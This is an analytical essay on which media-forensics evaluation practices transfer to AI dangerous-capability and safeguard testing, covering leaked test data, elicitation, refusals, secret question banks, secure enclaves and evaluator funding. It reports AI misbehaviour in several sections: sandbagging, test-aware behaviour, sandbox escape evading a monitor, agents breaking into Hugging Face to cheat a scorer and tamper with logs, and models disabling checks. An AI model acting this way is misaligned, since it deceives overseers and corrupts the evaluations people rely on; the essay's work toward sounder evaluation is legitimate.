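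Model B can answer 80% of the questions, but its developer has trained it to fail only on the 50 leaked ones. It gets none of those right and 40 of the others, for a total of 40. The evaluator passes it, although it can answer twice as many questions as Model A. On 50 new questions, A would get about 20 right and B about 40.

| Test | How a leak distorts it | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic detection | The detector learns the test images | Buyers trust a weak detector |
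| Dangerous capability | The model memorises the answers | The developer delays or restricts a fairly harmless model |
| Dangerous capability | The developer suppresses only the tested behaviour | The developer releases a dangerous model with too little protection |
| Safeguards | The developer blocks only the known attacks | The public trusts protections that a new attack gets round |

Suppression isn't necessarily dishonest, since a developer that sees a worrying answer has good reason to train the model not to give it. If the training removes the whole ability, the lower score is correct. But the score understates the model's ability if the training works only on questions like those in the test.

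A developer will examine a dangerous-capability test closely after a false alarm, because the false alarm costs it money. It has less reason to look for a mistake when the score is too low, because it can then release its model on time. The people at risk don't know there is anything to examine.

### Elicitation

The teams in MediFor tuned their own detectors because they had the strongest interest in scoring well. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the evaluator does most of the equivalent work, which is called elicitation. This means using prompting, tools and further training to bring out the best a model can do. An evaluator that does it badly will underestimate how dangerous the model is.

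The result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a hacking task on one attempt in five will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can retry for a few dollars.

Faulty tools can also hide a model's ability. In Anthropic's biology exercise, teams reported significant operational problems, which the company attributed partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model. Someone with better tools might have got more out of the model. A developer hoping for a low score has less reason to fix such a fault than a performer in a forensics challenge, who would have fixed it before the next round.

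Refusals are a further difficulty. AISI recently tested whether models could break out of sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitoring program watched their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's findings, reports that a pre-release Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, even with safeguards off. When it did try to escape the most weakly protected sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. If we count refusals as failures, its success rate falls to about 16%.

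NIST faced the same choice when detectors opted out of trials and reported both scores along with the response rate. For a dangerous capability, the 45% is arguably more relevant, since an attacker may get past the refusals. But it would be too high if the model had mainly refused attempts it would have failed.

An evaluator can't be sure when to stop elicitation, because a better prompt might still have worked. Further training might reveal a skill the model already had, or it might only teach the model to pass that particular test, as happened with the OpenMFC team that trained on the released images. An evaluator can check which of these happened by training the model on one set of tasks and testing it on another.

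### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, or its developer deliberately makes it do so. A developer could give the evaluator a weaker version of the model or poor tools. There is no evidence of sandbagging in the evaluations described here, but an evaluator working only through the developer's computers would have trouble ruling it out.

AISI has found that some models can sandbag when told to. As of its December 2025 report, it had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). But models have become considerably more capable since then, and a model that sandbagged well would leave little evidence.

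The same month, AISI published a trial of ten ways to detect sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Training on a correct example of the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved other models too, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limits of its assessment the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Forensics evaluators did not have this worry, because a detector that deliberately missed fakes would only have lost its team the contest.

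### Evaluation awareness

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this ability evaluation awareness.

The research behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, includes a pre-release test in which Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

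The 96% does not mean that the model behaved differently in those cases, or even that it concluded each time that it was in a test. To interpret the figure, we would want to know how often the possibility of a test also comes up in the model's ordinary work. If it comes up nearly all the time, the model may behave much the same in both settings, but if it comes up only in tests, good behaviour there is poor evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

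Anthropic uses a stricter measure. An investigator examines the model's internal activity as well as its words, and a judge scores how strongly any awareness of being tested affected a real choice. By this measure, awareness affected Mythos 5.2's behaviour in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

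An evaluator can directly measure how believing it is being tested affects a model's behaviour by changing what the model is told. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The design is still right, because it measures a change in behaviour instead of counting remarks in which the model suspects a test.

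Awareness can also make a model behave worse. After the incident with the real software developer, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

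XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised the test. The test result fits both explanations, but they lead to opposite predictions about how the models will behave in real use.

Evaluators have relied on models' written reasoning to catch sandbagging and awareness of being tested, but this reasoning is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that AISI estimates would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude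 that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to disguise.

A high capability score is more trustworthy than a low one. A model can't hack a difficult network just because it detects that it is being tested, so a high score is strong evidence of ability, provided that the model did not cheat or memorise the answers. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluator failed to bring it out, or that the model deliberately underperformed.

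### How much is too much?

NIST could rank detectors without deciding how good a detector had to be. A dangerous-capability evaluation, however, informs a decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

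DARPA could set SemaFor's targets as detection rates, but it is much harder to say what score would show that a model can replace a rare expert. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed its mind. Without a stated result, each new model can do a little better than the last and still be judged below the threshold. The August *Risk Report* also lists updates to the thresholds for new weapons and for automated research. A revision can make a threshold clearer or stricter, but a developer that sets its own thresholds can also move them when a model gets close.

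A numerical threshold would not remove all doubt. A model that answers 55 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 45% to 65%, so it might be above or below a threshold of 60%. An error of this size moves an entrant down a place or two in a ranking, but in a dangerous-capability test it could decide whether a company restricts a model. This is a reason to set the threshold below the level that would be dangerous.

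The lack of reference data is a deeper difficulty. For the polar bear picture, the journal recorded exactly what the manipulator had done. There is no equivalent record of whether a model is dangerous, and it would be unethical to find out by asking volunteers to make a weapon. Evaluators instead use harmless substitutes and expert judgement, so people can accept all the measurements and still disagree about the decision, as Mowshowitz and Anthropic did over automated research.

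### What carries over

These differences are easy to overstate. A safeguard test closely resembles a forensics test because the builder wants a high score, an adversary is looking for weaknesses, and new attacks make old results obsolete. Capability tests, like forensics tests, also need tasks that are new to the model. Memorised answers undermine a biology test as much as an image test, although in the biology test they inflate a score that the developer wants to be low.

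Fixing the rules in advance matters at least as much as it did in MediFor. A developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the score has the same freedom as a forensics team that picks its best system after seeing the results, but the stakes are higher. An evaluator with nothing to gain from the result protects against bias whether the builder wants a high score or a low one.

The comparison with the forensics challenges is weakest for low scores. In those challenges, an evaluator could rule out most causes of inflated scores by keeping its data secret and running the software itself. An evaluator of an AI model can take the same precautions and still report too low a score, because it did not find the right prompt or because the model detected the test and underperformed.

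## Which practices for test data and scoring transfer?

MediFor's evaluators had to protect their test from the people who built the detectors. AI evaluators have to protect theirs from developers too, and the model itself can refuse questions, look up answers or interfere with the scoring. Most of NIST's methods still make sense under these conditions, though several need changes. The parallels are mostly inferences from the records of both kinds of evaluation.

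### Who writes the questions

MediFor did not let detector teams supply test data, and this rule transfers to AI evaluations with little change, although it guards against a different incentive. A forensics team would have wanted fakes that were easy to detect. A developer has a reason to test its own model for dangerous capabilities with questions the model will fail, and to test its safeguards with attacks they already stop.

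Contractors wrote the secret prompts for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports that they worked under strict rules on secrecy and on where the prompts came from. MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even with the working groups that had defined the hazards. This resembles PAR's role in MediFor, where the people who made the test items were also separate from those who decided what to test.

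Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. A national institute should know its country's sensitivities better than a foreign contractor. But an evaluator that supplies its own questions also has to catch its own mistakes, as SemaFor's evaluator did.

OpenAI adapted ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, to test whether its own model cheats. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical forum post, says the company took some of the benchmark's hardest problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding test software. A model that takes the planted flag instead of the real one has probably left the intended task. The method is clever, but OpenAI built the model, chose the problems and presented the result as evidence of the model's good behaviour.

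NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which began in July 2026, is the closest match to MediFor's division of work. According to NIST (2026), data providers submit an unpublished data set and a task, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the tests on data that the model providers never see. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests: controlling quantum dots (641 trials), checking human genome variants (10,000) and recognising public safety events in images (3,000).

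None of these is a dangerous capability, and the programme started with results from a single example model. Still, the arrangement could suit dangerous-capability tests. A biosecurity laboratory could supply questions without learning how to run AI models, and NIST promises in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information. NIST would need a rule like SemaFor's to stop developers from supplying data for tests of their own models.

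MediFor's forgers could run a detector on their work to check that it was hard enough. This practice does not transfer to chatbot evaluations, because a question writer who pastes a draft into a chatbot reveals the question to the chatbot's developer. MLCommons avoided this by keeping a reserve of prompts that no model had ever processed, so nobody knows how hard those prompts are for a model.

Testing questions on people can help show whether they are solvable and how hard they are. ARC Prize, a non-profit that sets puzzles to measure reasoning, did this for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzle worlds. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, each puzzle world in the final set had been beaten by at least two people. All ten people who tried one of them succeeded, but only six of the 12 who tried another did. An evaluator could test biology questions on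 biologists in the same way, though this would cost more and more people would know the questions.

Developers can still advise the evaluator, as MediFor's performers could, because they know which tools and prompts suit their models. The evaluator can use their help on practice questions and then run the secret questions without them.

### How each run exposes the questions

In a container evaluation, the detector was sent to the secret data, but evaluators of most leading AI models have to send their secret questions to the model. Trask and colleagues point out that an evaluator who uses a developer's interface reveals the prompts to the developer in plain text. The developer could train on them deliberately, or someone could add a stored log to the training data by accident. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) explains that when a company keeps its training data private, outsiders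 can't know whether a model trained on a particular test.

Sequestration therefore transfers, but each run risks leaking the questions into a later model's training data. Outsiders can't observe such leaks, so the evaluator may never find out about one, and any estimate of the risk is only an illustration. If the chance were 5% per run, the chance of at least one leak after 20 runs would be 64%. An evaluator with 1,000 questions could divide them into ten sets of 100 and use each set for only two runs. Each set would then have about a 10% chance of leaking, but the margin of error on a score would grow from about 3 percentage points to about 10.

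Published benchmarks leak. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they tested. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that contamination inflates scores more when there is more of it and when the model is larger. The effect of model size is a problem for dangerous-capability tests because the models of most concern are usually large.

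Hugging Face's *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) gives two commonly quoted figures: roughly 3% of benchmark questions can be retrieved directly from public sources, and performance drops by 15% when this leakage is removed. Fixing a leak of 3% of the questions can lower the overall score by at most 3 percentage points, so the 15% must either describe the leaked questions alone or be a relative fall for a low-scoring model, for example from 20% to 17%.

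A model with internet access can also look up the answers during a test, which NIST calls solution contamination. In NIST's own runs of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, models searched the web for flags and walkthroughs. In at least 0.3% of the logs, a model succeeded by cheating. That hardly changes an average score, but it could matter if a decision depends on whether the model solved one very hard task.

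### Secure enclaves

The surest way to keep a benchmark secret is to run the model on the evaluator's own machines. This is easy for a model that anyone can download. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a leading proprietary model for this purpose. Most evaluators have to rely on a contract instead. ARC Prize, for example, requires every provider whose models it tests to agree not to retain ARC Prize's data.

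In 2026, several organisations tried a technical alternative, the secure enclave. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, with keys that even the computer's owner can't read. A test in an enclave works roughly as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave on a rented cloud computer.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave.
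3. The developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
4. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends out the agreed results and shuts down.

The check in the third step is called remote attestation. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses it to let others verify a safety test they did not run.

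Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a trial of this method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The research institute AVERI tested the model with AILuminate's reserve prompts, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute then tested it with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers set during training. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that coordinated the test. Its previous trial, in 2024, used only an old public model and five rows of a biology data set.

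The trial shows that the method can work, but the evaluators still had to trust Google heavily. An enclave stays secret only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together to break it. Google owned both the cloud and the model, so one of the two companies the evaluators had to trust also had the most reason to look at the prompts. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software was running. AVERI knew and accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the model's code, because some of it was proprietary. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, disclose these last two limits. Renting the enclave from another cloud company would remove part of the problem.

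Overhead may be less of an obstacle than with MediFor's containers. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5% and say that most of the effort now goes into legal agreements and code review. But the trial used a single graphics processor, and the largest models need many. With enclaves, as with containers, a developer also can't see the input on which its software failed.

NIST seems interested in the approach. AgentScout's *NIST CAISI Partners with OpenMined for Secure AI Evaluation Methods* (2026) reports that CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in April. Medicine has a similar need. Mitchell's *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (2026) describes a service that tests medical AI on patients' records without revealing the records or the model's code.

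### Releasing questions in stages

NIST released some of its test data and kept the rest secret. ARC Prize does much the same. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists three main parts of ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle set that preceded ARC-AGI-3:

| Part | Tasks | Who can see the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 400 | Anyone | Training and practice |
| Semi-private | 120 | ARC Prize, and companies whose models it tests through their interfaces | Testing commercial models, and leaderboard scores during contests |
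| Private | 120 | ARC Prize | Final contest rankings |

ARC Prize recognizes that questions in the middle part may not stay secret after it has sent them to several companies, so it keeps another set that it has never sent to any. As a result, the leading commercial models get the less secure questions, while contest entrants get the most secure ones. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities would instead want to reserve its most secure questions for the most capable models, which enclaves might eventually make possible.

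Stages also help an evaluator detect contamination. If a model scores 85% on public questions and 60% on secret ones, it has probably learned something that applies only to the public set. This comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, which is another reason to try questions on people first. ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from hidden tasks, so a company can't advertise its result on the public tasks as verified.

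In a test of dangerous capabilities, the public questions have to cover a safer subject than the private ones. An evaluator can't publish 400 questions and answers about making a virus more infectious, but it could publish questions in the same format about a harmless organism, so that developers can check that their models understand the task. The public questions would then be less useful for detecting contamination, because a gap between public and private scores might only reflect the difference in subject.

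### Can outsiders trust a secret test?

When a test is secret, the public can't check it for mistakes in the answer key, ambiguous questions, or a choice of subjects that suits one developer, and has to trust the evaluator.

MediFor's remedy was to release part of the test, with its answers, after the teams had taken it. An AI evaluator can do the same, but it should choose the part at random, because otherwise it could release only its best questions. It should also publish a digital fingerprint of every question before the test, so that outsiders can confirm the released questions are the ones it used. If 4% of the test's answers are wrong, a random release of 100 questions will contain about four mistakes, which should be enough to alert outsiders to a problem with the rest.

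The main drawback of releasing questions is that the evaluator can't reuse them in a secret test. A bank of 600 questions that loses 100 after each round will be empty after six rounds unless someone pays for new ones. Developers can also study the released questions to learn the writers' habits, as MediFor's teams could learn the forgers' habits.

Releasing test questions on some subjects would be dangerous. Hacking tasks based on flaws that companies have already fixed are fairly safe to publish, but a good question about weapons may help someone build one. For such subjects, the evaluator could show a random sample of the questions to a second organisation with the right clearance. The public would still have to trust the two organisations, but would no longer depend on the evaluator alone.

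### Protecting the test from the model

AI agents have tried to find out how they were being scored, which the forensic detectors NIST tested could not do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI first reported that they did so to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

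METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated and published their findings in August. They reached a different view of the motive, which noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises as the agents mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they had developed a method of cheating that worked across the benchmark. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

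NIST had to sequester its test data from competitors. An evaluator of AI agents also has to keep the answers, the scoring program and the logs where the agents can't reach them, even if the agents escape their sandbox. Separating the agents from one another also matters, because one agent's discovery can help all the others.

The evaluator also needs evidence other than what the agents wrote. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts in the sample the investigators examined were spoofed. This also weakens any conclusion about motive, which investigators have to infer largely from what the agents wrote.

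It is less clear whether an evaluator should still publish its scoring software, as NIST did. Publication lets outsiders find errors and gives agents less reason to break in to learn how the scorer works, but it also shows agents how to fool the scorer. A reasonable compromise is to publish the definition of success, keep the checking program secret, and have people review a sample of the successes. The test should not depend on that secrecy, though, because a capable agent may work out the program's weaknesses anyway.

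NIST found milder examples, which it calls grader gaming, in its own logs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, some models disabled the checks that their code was supposed to pass. At least 0.2% of the logs contained successes achieved this way. On an internal hacking benchmark, models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. An evaluator that looked only at total scores would have counted these as successes.

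Planted flags, like those OpenAI added to ExploitGym, can catch some of this behaviour, but a model that recognises them can avoid them and still cheat elsewhere. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. That would help other evaluators fix their tests before models cheat on them in the same way.

### Refusals as unanswered trials

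NIST's way of reporting opt-outs, the trials a detector declined to answer, transfers almost unchanged. An evaluator can treat a model's refusals as opt-outs and report the score on all questions, the score on answered questions and the response rate.

Suppose a model takes a test of 200 questions about dangerous biology. It refuses 80, answers 120 and gets 90 right. The developer then turns off the safeguards, and the evaluator asks the 80 refused questions again. The model now answers 70 of them and gets 28 right.

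| | Safeguards on | After the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 118 |
| Response rate | 60% | 95% |
| Score on all questions | 45% | 59% |
| Score on answered questions | 75% | 62% |
| Possible score if the model had answered everything | 45% to 85% | 59% to 64% |

If the threshold for concern is 60%, a developer could quote the 45% and a critic could quote the 75%. Neither figure is a good estimate of what the model knows. The model answered only 40% of the formerly refused questions correctly, which means it had mostly refused questions it found hard, so the 75% was too high. The second attempt made the range much narrower, but the range still included scores above and below the threshold.

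In MediFor, the score on all trials kept teams from gaining by skipping some. The incentive is reversed in a dangerous-capability test, where refusals lower the score on all questions and the developer may welcome a low score. The evaluator should therefore base its decision on the upper end of the range of possible scores until it has found a way to get answers to the refused questions.

NIST's practice of counting crashes as answers has to change for the same reason. If an AI evaluator scores a crash or a lost connection as a wrong answer, a faulty system will look safe. The evaluator should rerun those questions, or at least report them separately.

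If a safeguard test contains only dangerous requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The test also needs harmless requests, such as a student's question about how vaccines work, and the evaluator should report how many of those the model refuses. NIST's measure of detection at a fixed false alarm rate transfers directly to filters that give each request a risk score.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers part of this. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union. The guidance asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on, justify the choice and record any attempts to bypass them. It acknowledges that there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals and recommends searching the logs for them. Adding NIST's three figures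 would show readers how much the refusals matter.

### Standard and adapted set-ups

A model's score also depends on the software around it, which may provide tools, store notes or control when the model stops. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% in the standard one. ARC Prize verified both results, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard set-up.

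Fable led Astra by almost nine points in the standard set-up, although comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% would suggest that Astra was well ahead. To find out which model is better with adapted software, an evaluator would have to give both developers the same chance to adapt it.

Which score matters depends on the purpose. The International Network advises evaluators to grade all answers the same way, but to let prompts and settings vary when testing what a model is capable of. For a dangerous capability, the adapted set-up is usually more relevant, because a determined attacker will also adapt the tools. A buyer choosing between models may care more about the standard set-up. Once evaluators have run both, reporting both scores takes little extra work.

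The danger with adapting a set-up is that one can fit it to the test questions, much as NIST fitted its thresholds to the answer key when it scored maps. The International Network calls tuning on the final questions "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It suggests separating the questions into three sets:

- two to five questions for getting to know how the model behaves;
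- 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings;
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which the evaluator does not look at while tuning.

With 500 questions, this might leave 125 for the final score, which would then have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, compared with about four for the full 500. The Network stresses that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more.

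Staged release can avoid some of this loss, because an evaluator can tune on questions it has already released and save all the secret ones for the final run. MediFor's teams used old test data in much the same way. The tuning carries over only if the old questions are similar enough to the new ones, which may be a problem if the evaluator has published only the harmless ones.

### What NIST now recommends

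The Network built its guidance on AI 800-2, a NIST draft of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network was still citing the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

Much of the draft would be familiar to someone who had worked on MediFor. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft advises evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they choose a test, make results comparable between models, reflect real use, report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the test. The draft also treats internet access as an especially important decision, because a model may find the answers online. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST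 AI 800-2* (2026), a response from an outside group, notes that the draft counts an agent's supporting software, budget and stopping rules among a test's settings. An evaluator following this approach would report each of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores with the set-up that produced it.

MediFor's record is more useful than the Network's guidance on how to make a test and keep it secret. The guidance assumes that evaluators will use existing tests and does not cover how to build one. It says little about secrecy beyond noting that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. It also leaves out safeguard tests and refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents. These are large gaps for anyone who wants to test for dangerous capabilities.

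### The best of many scores

NIST's rule that each team name its primary system in advance would also suit AI developers, who can enter many versions of a model. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Trask and colleagues, found that one leading company tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and then published the top scorer.

A company may be tempted to pick the version of its system that scores lowest on a dangerous-capability test, so the evaluator should test the version that the company will release and count every attempt. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators settle their methods and aims before collecting data. This extends NIST's rule from the choice of system to the whole test.

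Selective scoring, in which NIST scored one type of edit at a time, is even more useful for dangerous capabilities. A model that is poor at most of biology but excellent at one step in making a pathogen may be dangerous, and an average score would hide that. The Network mentions worst-case statistics as suitable for assessing risk.

But the more subjects an evaluator scores separately, the more false alarms it will get. Suppose a test covers 20 subjects with 20 questions each, and a model can answer 45% of the questions in every subject. If the threshold is 60%, or 12 correct answers, the model has a 13% chance of reaching it in any one subject and about a 94% chance of reaching it in at least one of the 20.

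NIST's newer statistical work, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on similar questions it hasn't been asked. NIST illustrates the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. The second kind of accuracy is what matters when deciding whether a model is dangerous, because attackers won't limit themselves to the test questions.

The practical way to check a suspicious score is to test that subject again on new questions. In the example, a model that reached the threshold by luck would have a 13% chance of doing so again. An evaluator therefore needs a reserve of secret questions in every subject, including those where it doesn't expect trouble.

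## Which rules on money, access and publication transfer?

A bank of secret questions is useful only if the evaluator can pay the people who write them, access the model, and report the results. In MediFor, DARPA handled all three by contract because it paid both the builders and the testers. The leading AI companies pay for their own research, so a government can't make testing a condition of funding.

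### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies mainly on donations. It has never taken money from an AI company and turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. The UK's AISI is among its donors.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, charges developers for its services. It says in *We are committed to transparency* that it does this to avoid subsidising private companies, and that it gives discounts to non-profits and public bodies. The argument has some force, because when METR tested Mythos 5.2 without pay, its donors covered the cost of work that Anthropic then used in its system card.

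Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress and makes benchmarks, falls between the two. According to its *Our funding*, most of its money comes from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with AI companies, including Google. Its *Support us* lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024.

An evaluator that refuses cash may still depend on developers for free model access or credits. METR uses a large amount of free model access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, which helped run the double-blind test of Gemini, takes no cash from frontier companies or their executives but accepts free credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind. Credits are less tempting than cash because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them. But if a developer stopped supplying them after a bad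 report, the evaluator would have to find the money elsewhere or run fewer tests.

Refusing fees also makes hiring harder. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, explains that METR has to assess increasingly complex arguments about how companies trained their models and why those models are safe. It therefore needs people who might otherwise work for those companies, and has to compete with the companies' pay.

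Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after leading policy research at OpenAI, has suggested that "auditees can pay but not select". Much of the danger in a fee comes from letting the developer choose its evaluator. The developer will be tempted to rehire whichever evaluator caused it the least trouble, and evaluators know this, so they have a reason to be lenient. If someone else assigns the evaluator, being lenient no longer wins business. MediFor's performers likewise had no say in who tested them.

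Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are the developers. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as something its member firms use "where appropriate". If the Forum also chose the evaluators, developers would still be picking their own testers, though jointly, so a separate body would have to assign the work.

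Governments can also pay evaluators directly, as DARPA did. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender by the AI Office for outside help in assessing models, with separate contracts for subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That is close to the $11.2 million total of PAR's SemaFor contract, so governments can easily afford such testing.

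### FrontierMath

In 2024, Epoch AI let a developer pay for a test of the developer's own models. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI has the problems and the solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it gets only the problems.
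- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal publicly that OpenAI was involved.

Epoch asked for that last permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but the announcement did not name OpenAI. OpenAI agreed shortly before it presented its o3 model in December, with a record score on FrontierMath. Epoch then named OpenAI as a partner, but did not explain who owned the problems or who had the answers until January 2025, after the funding had drawn criticism online.

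Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known any of this. The contract had allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch accepted that it should have done so systematically. In a reply that appears in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch also said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material.

Nothing in Epoch's account suggests that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer that has the answers can benefit from them without training on them. It could score several versions of a model, or several prompts, against the answers and report the best result. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule this out, and outsiders can't check a verbal promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot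 Glazer, who believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

Epoch was still finalising those problems when it published its clarification, so the record score came out before the check on it existed. The check is also fairly weak. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would typically score from about 13% to 37% on a set of 50, so an unfair advantage of several points could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI was also to receive the 50 problems without the solutions, and a company with skilled mathematicians could work out some of the answers.

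DARPA also paid for test data, but it had no detector in the contest. The equivalent in MediFor would have been for Kitware to pay for the forgeries, own them and hold most of the answer key. Still, Epoch was not clearly wrong to take the money, since it had approached several potential funders and a benchmark of this size is expensive. But it could have required that OpenAI receive no answers and that both organizations be free to name the sponsor from the first day. If Epoch had insisted on the second condition, OpenAI might have refused, but mathematicians and readers would at least have known what kind of test they were dealing with.

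### Access by agreement

AI evaluators mostly get access to models because developers agree to give it. The full texts of CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI don't appear to be public, and neither do those of the British AISI's agreements. So outsiders can't tell how much notice a developer must give, how long a test may last, or who decides what to publish.

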